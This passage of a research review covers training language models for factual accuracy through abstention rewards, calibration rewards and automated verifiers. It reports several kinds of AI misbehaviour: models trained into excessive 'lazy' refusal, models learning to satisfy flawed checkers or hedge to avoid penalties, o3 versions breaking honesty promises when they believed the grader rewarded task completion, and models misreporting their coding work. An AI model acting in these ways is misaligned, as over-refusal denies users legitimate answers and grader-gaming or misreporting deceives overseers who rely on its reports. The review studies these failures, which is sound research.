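Offline training did much worse. Wei and colleagues score truthfulness as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When given documents, Llama-3.1-8B averaged −10.1 after DPO on fixed pairs and 25.6 after TruthRL. Refreshing the pairs raised the DPO score to 12.6 by the third round, but the score fell to −2.0 in the fourth.

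### Why finer rewards did not help

Wei and colleagues tried a more detailed reward, which gave a full point for declining questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts and −1 for any other response to them. This improved results with the two-valued reward but lowered TruthRL's average truthfulness score from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the fixed list of unknown questions, which became outdated as the model changed.

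They also tried three ways of adding a score for reasoning quality. On CRAG with documents, the truthfulness score was 37.2 without this addition and between 35.6 and 37.0 with it. One version raised reasoning quality from 56.6 to 59.1 but lowered the truthfulness score by about a point.

Changing the value of declining had a larger effect. If declining earns a, the threshold is (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Truthfulness score |
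|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for declining is best, but their truthfulness score also counts declining as 0, which favours the model trained that way. If the score gave half a point for declining, the last model would win by 51.6 to 49.2. The last two rows fit the theory well. The last model gave about 6 fewer right answers and 4 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the model before it, so roughly 63% of the extra answers it withheld would have been right, which is between the two thresholds of 50% and 75%.

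*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the reward for declining controls the trade-off. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In a later experiment with TruthRL, described below, the reward had much less control over the trade-off.

### Short and long answers together

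*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* combines a reward for short answers with one for long ones. On short questions, a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0.1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the model's chance of being right is above 10%, a threshold far below TruthRL's.

| Reward | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Threshold |
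|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary right-or-wrong reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| *Enhancing Reliability* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Stated penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

(Under Binary RAR an answer can never earn more than a refusal, so only the KL penalty and early stopping keep the model answering.)

Even a 10% threshold cut Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on SimpleQA from 70.6% to 13.0%, while its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. The model had been right on fewer than 4% of the questions it attempted, so declining most of them was the correct policy at this threshold. On TriviaQA, which has easier questions, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

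Another model, MiMo-7B, learned to decline questions before it learned to answer more of them correctly. In the first 40 training steps, its error rate on TriviaQA dropped steeply while its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy began to climb only after the error rate levelled off.

With the all-or-nothing reward for long answers, Qwen3-4B's results depended on how much it knew. On biographies, correct claims per response rose from about 4.8 to 6.1, and wrong claims fell from 11.8 to 1.9. On LongFact, where 90% of its claims were already right, it lost about 6 correct claims per response along with 2 wrong ones.

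The trained Qwen3-4B also declined about 30% of requests for biographies, although the training had rewarded refusals only on short questions. The paper counts a response with no claims as fully correct, so most of the rise in fully correct biographies, from 5% to 44%, probably came from refusals.

### When refusal becomes the default

Refusing is easy to learn because one sentence works for every question. Several experiments show training that went too far.

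Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during TruthRL training with a rule-based check. The trained model gave wrong answers to 3.6% of CRAG questions and right answers to almost none, so it must have declined to answer about 96%. A rule-based check can reject a right answer that is worded unexpectedly, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

R-Tuning generalized poorly to a new subject. After R-Tuning on CRAG's factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. With TruthRL instead, the model answered 84.6% correctly and declined 2.7%.

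TruthRL's threshold for answering did not transfer perfectly either. When the model was given documents, about 74% of the answers it gave on CRAG were right, compared with just under 49% on MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning. The model declined much more often on MuSiQue, but it would have done slightly better there by declining every question.

Training for refusal can also affect unrelated skills. In *Enhancing Reliability*, Qwen3-4B's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition fell from 62.5% to 55.0% in one version of the training and stayed the same in another, while MiMo-7B's score rose in both. The paper suggests that Qwen's score may have fallen because the mathematics data used in this training was worse than the data in Qwen's original training.

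*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most severe failure, in which a penalty that is correct in theory can train a model to decline questions it almost always gets right. If most training questions are too hard, answering everything loses points on average, and the quickest way to improve is to answer less often in general. If the questions share the same internal signal, this also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones.

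The model then has trouble recovering. If it answers with probability a, the training gradient on that choice is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 and about 0.001 when a is 0.001. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, pulls the model back towards its starting point, but this pull shrinks by the same factor and so is weak when it is needed. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress.

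Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median probability stayed at 1.000. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

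GRPO adds a second problem, because dividing by the spread of rewards can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. In a group of eight responses where seven decline and one is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A correct answer in its place would have an advantage of +2.65. So once a model declines nearly everything, the effective confidence threshold for answering is 50%, even if the designer chose 90%.

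These experiments used training questions chosen to make always answering a poor strategy, and they required the model to decide with its first token whether to answer or refuse. TruthRL, whose penalty of 1 already corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, did not collapse, perhaps because its questions were easier on average. The result is stronger evidence that the mix of training questions can cause problems than that every penalty will fail.

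Other researchers have adjusted the reward to prevent excessive refusal. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies models that search the web, which tend towards "lazy refusal" because declining is easier than a long search. Its reward for declining is lower on questions the model is likely to get right, and drops further if the model starts to refuse too much. *TIAR* (2026) reweights TruthRL's rewards and aims to teach refusal on unanswerable questions without harming other answers. A bare refusal also gives the user nothing to act on, so Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and say what information is missing. They checked that explanation as part of the reward.

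### Better refusals or better answers?

A model can lower its error rate by declining questions at random, so a lower error rate does not show that it has learned which questions to decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* by comparing methods when they answered the same share of questions.

An alternative to abstention training is to withhold an answer when the model's estimated confidence in it falls below a threshold, as GopherCite did. One way to estimate confidence is semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Across three models and three sets of questions, the original model had answered incorrectly about 84% of the questions that the TruthRL-trained models declined. When the same number of questions were declined based on semantic entropy,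 the figure was 85%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more correct answers, which any training for accuracy might provide.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models for accuracy alone and added the threshold afterwards. Their best estimate of confidence came from a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this combination's error rate averaged 1.5 points below TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came entirely from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on the other two models. The methods are about equally accurate, but an operator can change an external threshold at any time.

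Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for declining to answer. In eight of nine settings, this changed how often it answered by less than five points. In Wei and colleagues' own test, the same change in reward moved the rate by 18 points. Only Wei and colleagues' test gave the models documents, which may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, changing the reward for declining does not reliably control how often a model answers.

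### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also state how confident it is and leave the decision to the user. The reward for this has to be highest, on average, when the model reports its actual confidence. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) combine a point for correctness with the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

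R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

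*Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, treats confidence as a bet. The reward is log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong, so a more confident model gains a little more when it is right and loses much more when it is wrong. The average reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is also highest at q = p. The table shows both rewards for a model that is right 70% of the time.

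| Stated confidence | RLCR reward | Betting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −0.61 |
| 99% | 0.41 | −1.39 |

The betting reward penalizes near-certain wrong answers much more harshly. The penalty is 4.6 at 99% confidence and would be infinite at 100%, so in practice confidence has to stay below 100%.

Models trained with RLCR were as accurate as models trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and much better calibrated, both on the kinds of question they had trained on and on others. Ordinary training made calibration worse. *Rewarding Doubt* also substantially improved calibration, and the improvement carried over to new tasks without further training.

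The correctness term in RLCR stops a model from getting a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which the Brier score alone would allow. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than RLCR does, because p² is almost flat near zero and so gives the model little incentive to improve on the hardest questions.

Their own version doubled that weight, required an answer to every question and applied the threshold only afterwards. On a mixture of questions like the one that had caused the collapse, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they read the confidence from a probe rather than from what the model said, and they cite evidence that models' stated confidence reflects commitment to an answer more than its correctness.

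A model can be perfectly calibrated and still state confidence levels that don't help its user. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones, in equal numbers. If it states 60% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers are more likely to be right. Its average Brier penalty is 0.24. If it instead states 95% on easy questions and 25% on hard ones, the penalty falls to about 0.12. A proper scoring rule like this one therefore rewards a model for separating the questions it is likely to get right from those it isn't, as well as for matching its average accuracy.

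### Confidence in long answers

A long answer with a percentage after every claim would be hard to read. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) judges confidence by its effect on a reader. A text is linguistically calibrated if its readers can make well-calibrated predictions about related questions.

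Band and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B by imitation to write passages with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". During reinforcement learning, a second model read each passage and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. Llama 2's reward rose with the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. In automatic and human evaluations, the trained model was significantly better calibrated than models trained for factuality, with similar accuracy. The result also held for scientific and biomedical questions and for biographies, none of which were in the training data.

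This reward discourages a model from hedging unless it is unsure. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the text is so vague that the reader gives each one 25%. The reward is log 0.25, or −1.39. If the text leads the reader to put 80% on one answer and split the rest evenly, and that answer is right 80% of the time, the average reward is higher, at −0.72.

Rewards based on counting claims offer less protection. If a checker accepts "may have been born in Beijing" as correct, a model can keep its wrong guesses and add "may" to each. If the checker treats every hedge as an error, the model learns to sound certain or to omit the claim. A general reward for humility can also make a model hedge on questions with obvious answers, as happened with InstructGPT. Band and colleagues' method avoids judging the hedges, but it scores a passage only through the questions put to the reader, so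 it does not penalize a confident error that no question covers.

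## How far do the gains reach beyond the tests?

When the verifier used to compute a factuality reward makes a mistake, training reinforces the wrong response, and researchers may not notice if they test the trained model with a similar verifier.

### Where verifiers go wrong

Some errors come from the sources, which may lack a true claim or be out of date. Under Binary RAR, a model that correctly named a newly appointed minister could contradict a saved page from the previous year and lose its reward. The stored verdicts in Baichuan's medical training could also become outdated.

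Claim extraction causes other errors. An extractor may count one fact several times, as SAFE's did. Missing a claim may matter more in training, because the model isn't penalized for a falsehood in a sentence that the extractor skips. Since VeriScore skips advice, a model could in principle avoid a penalty by phrasing a doubtful fact as advice.

Judges also have tastes, which a policy can learn to satisfy, as the Binary RAR project found.

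Few training papers measure how often their verifier is wrong. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does so for faithfulness, which should be easier to check than factuality because the source is supplied. It uses RAGTruth, a set of responses in which people have marked the passages that the source does not support. The table shows how well several models identified responses with at least one such passage. The last two rows show versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task.

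| Checker | Hallucinated responses it caught | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 54.8% |
| Trained by imitation | 56.2% | 81.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 85.9% |

The large general models caught almost every hallucination, but about half of their flags were false alarms according to the human labels, though some of these may have been real errors that the annotators missed. The small trained checkers raised fewer false alarms but missed more hallucinations. If the checkers were used as a reward, false alarms would penalise accurate detail and encourage a model to say less, while missed hallucinations would leave some falsehoods unpunished.

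### How training finds the blind spots

Suppose a verifier accepts every true response and has a 10% chance of accepting each false one. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, true responses earn 1 and false ones earn 0.1 on average, so training still strongly favours true responses.

But verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. If a popular myth appears on the pages a search returns, the verifier will probably accept it every time. Suppose the verifier always accepts the same tenth of false responses and always rejects the other false ones. The table shows the results of applying the exact solution to the training objective, with β at 0.1, to an easier question and a harder one.

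| Share of responses | Easier, before | Easier, after | Harder, before | Harder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 91% | 10% | 53% |
| False and rejected | 45% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| False and accepted | 5% | 9% | 9% | 47% |

The model becomes much more accurate on both questions, but the errors that the verifier cannot detect nearly double on the easier question and grow fivefold on the harder one, because they earn the same reward as correct answers. The verifier now accepts every response, so the error rate measured with it would be zero, while the real rates are 9% and 47%. The verifier accepted 10% of the original model's false responses but accepts all of the trained model's, so a verifier's error rate measured before training is a poor guide to its error rate afterwards.

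Roit and colleagues' summariser shows a similar gap in practice. Far more of its summaries passed the classifier that supplied its reward than passed review by human raters.

### When similar checkers train and grade

A second verifier helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example above, one that caught 90% of the errors the first had missed would find about 8 of the 9 points of hidden error on the easier question. A verifier that missed all the same errors as the first would find none.

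In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues used different models to score answers in training and testing, but kept the same procedure. Answers also improved when scored with GPT-4o, which played no part in training. This suggests that the policy had not merely learned to score well with the small Llama model that judged relevance. But a myth that ranks highly in search results could pass the checks in both training and testing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training against one set of checking tools could bias the model towards their quirks.

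Human raters can catch mistakes that automatic checkers have in common. The few available comparisons suggest that automatic scores are more reliable for measuring how much a model has improved than how accurate it is. Roit and colleagues' classifier measured a gain of 31 points, while their raters found 29. Tian and colleagues' human checkers confirmed the gain on biographies but found only two thirds of the automatically measured gain on medical answers.

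Such ratings are rare in online training for open-ended answers. Band and colleagues included a human evaluation of calibration, but Chen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues report no human ratings of their trained models' responses. At the estimated $4 per response that deterred the first group, checking 100 responses from the original model and 100 from the trained one would cost about $800, a modest sum for a project that used 72 high-end GPUs. Responses on difficult subjects might cost more to check than the biographies behind the estimate.

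Training may also make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave versions of OpenAI's o3 opposite beliefs about what their grader rewarded, and found that versions from later in reinforcement learning acted on those beliefs more on some coding and alignment tasks. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

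The experiment used a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training, and did not test factuality rewards, so it does not show that rewarding accurate claims trains models to satisfy a checker. It does suggest caution about high factuality scores, because a model that has learned to state the truth and one that has learned to satisfy its checker would behave alike wherever the checker is right. They would differ on claims the checker gets wrong, and perhaps when the model sees no sign of a checker.

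### HARPO: faithful and creative

Even when training reliably improves accuracy, it may make a model worse at other kinds of writing. Wang and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing grounding reward halved their model's win rate in creative writing. Yu and colleagues at Huawei developed HARPO to prevent this by rewarding faithfulness and writing quality together.

Its reward comes from the checker in the last row of the table of checkers. The checker marks any passages in a response that the supplied text does not support. If it marks nothing, the response earns 1 point plus a writing score based on comparison with a reference answer. If it marks anything, the response gets no writing score, so good prose cannot offset a hallucination. The response also loses points in proportion to the marked share of its text. For example, a response with a tenth of its text marked scores −0.1.

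The order of the training data also matters. At the start, 95% of the prompts call for creative writing and the rest test faithfulness. The creative share falls gradually, to about 69% halfway through and 5% at the end.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns show the share of responses that the checker flagged, for summaries and for answers to questions about documents. The last two show scores on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts and its hard general prompts.

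| Training | Flagged summaries | Flagged answers | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Writing reward only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5% | 12.4% |

Each reward on its own damaged what the other measured. The faithfulness reward quickly made summaries shorter and cut the creative-writing score by over 40%. The writing reward made summaries steadily longer and more than tripled the share that the checker flagged. HARPO kept most of the gain in faithfulness and still raised the creative-writing score by more than half. Simply averaging the two rewards did slightly better than HARPO on creative writing but worse on summaries and hard prompts.

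Much of HARPO's advantage seems to come from the order of the prompts. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of prompts at random, the checker flagged 4.1% of summaries. When they reversed the order, it flagged 9.6%, more than before training. The creative-writing score, however, rose to 34.3%. The last prompts in training appear to have the most influence, so training for style after HARPO might undo some of the gain in faithfulness.

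HARPO also improved every reported score for four other Qwen models, which have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The creative-writing gains ranged from 7.7 points for the largest model to 0.3 for a 3-billion-parameter model. Each experiment was run only once, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues caution that the same checker supplied both the reward and the reported hallucination rates. Among RAGTruth's summaries, the checker flagged only 61% of those with hallucinations, and 81% of its flags were correct. If those rates also apply to the untrained Qwen3-4B, a rough calculation suggests that about 10% of its summaries contained hallucinations and that the checker missed them in about 4% of all summaries. Training did not reward the model for removing the errors that the checker missed. If they all remained, the real rate would have fallen by about half, from about 10%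 to about 5%, while the reported rate fell by 85%. That would still be a substantial improvement, but only human ratings or an independent checker could establish its true size.

ArenaHard's own automatic judge produced the creative-writing scores, so they do not depend on the same checker. They are stronger evidence that HARPO avoided the usual damage to style, provided this judge does not share the training judge's preferences.

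### Which models, languages and subjects?

Most online factuality experiments have used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Yu and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion and say they have not tested whether their results extend to models of 70 billion or more, or to mathematics and code. When the models had documents to read, TruthRL reduced wrong answers much less for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for the 8-billion-parameter version, which made more errors before training. The same training may therefore improve large models less than small ones.

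Almost all the standard benchmarks are in English. HalluQA, the Chinese test that Li and Ng used, is an exception, but it measures the results of training, not whether a verifier works well in Chinese. A verifier that relies on Wikipedia or web search would probably reject more true claims in a language with fewer pages, and so push the model to leave out more detail.

The research on open questions also covers a narrow range of subjects, mostly biographies, trivia and encyclopedia topics. Medicine is the main specialist field. Yuan and colleagues found that training on biographies transferred poorly to other kinds of question, so a gain on one subject is weak evidence of a gain in others, such as law or engineering.

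The experiments also do not closely resemble how people use assistants. Chen and colleagues trained and tested their model without a search tool and suggest that future training could include one. A model with search needs to recognise when to look something up and which pages to trust. A reward for recalling facts from memory does not directly teach either skill.

### What is known about deployed models?

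The broadest public figures for commercial models come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer counts as 0.

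The best scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The highest score on 1 November 2026 was 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models, so memorising published questions is unlikely to explain the improvement.

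The test's "hallucination rate" is unusual because it divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a fully correct answer, rather than how often its answers are wrong.

The difference is large for two leading models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The table's approximate figures follow from the published scores and the definitions.

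| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly right | about 36% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Claude had the highest accuracy, but Gemini had the highest net score. Per hundred questions, Claude gave about 9 more right answers than Gemini and about 17 more wrong ones. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, Gemini would score about 44 and Claude about 2. A user who can easily check answers might still prefer Claude.

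Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its low rate reflects how often it declined to answer or answered only partially, as well as its knowledge.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, a document describing the model's safety and testing, reported "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August versions of two models, describes a test in which a language model with web access looked for factual errors in responses to three sets of prompts. The first set represented fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, the second came from conversations in which users had reported an error, and the third contained difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced error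 rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by over 60% on the third set and about 30% on the others.

These figures may be biased in two ways. First, a test built from an older model's mistakes favours its successor, because even a new model that is no more accurate overall will make different mistakes. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Sol improved about as much on the set that did not depend on user reports. Second, shorter responses have less room for errors. On the main HealthBench test, Sol's responses were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If its other responses were similarly shorter, that could explain only part of a 60% reduction. OpenAI also warns that the prompts are deliberately difficult, so the error rates do not show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

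According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol on user-flagged conversations, especially at low reasoning settings. The card also reports tests of what the models say about their own work, which can't be checked against an encyclopedia. On coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into misreporting its work, Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. For agents that carry out long tasks, such errors may matter as much as getting facts about the world wrong.

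OpenAI's cards reveal little about what caused the improvements. Their sections on training describe data filtering and, for Astra, reinforcement learning for reasoning, but do not mention a factuality reward, though OpenAI may have used one. The Baichuan-M3 report does give the formula for the factuality reward used to train a medical model. Meta's researchers released the code and data for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, but that project trained an experimental 8-billion-parameter model and does not show how Meta trains its products. Artificial Analysis's scores measure Google's and Anthropic's models from outside, so they do not show how the companies trained them.

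A lower error rate could have several causes besides factuality training. A larger model may know more, and Artificial Analysis suggested in 2025 that size and pretraining might explain why xAI's Grok 4 led on accuracy at the time. In Hu and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning sharply reduced some models' errors without any change in training. Web search, shorter responses and more frequent refusals can also lower the rate. Successive commercial models may differ in all these ways at once, and OpenAI's published hallucination results are comparisons between one released model and the next. Baichuan came closer to isolating the effect of training by comparing results with and without its factuality reward.
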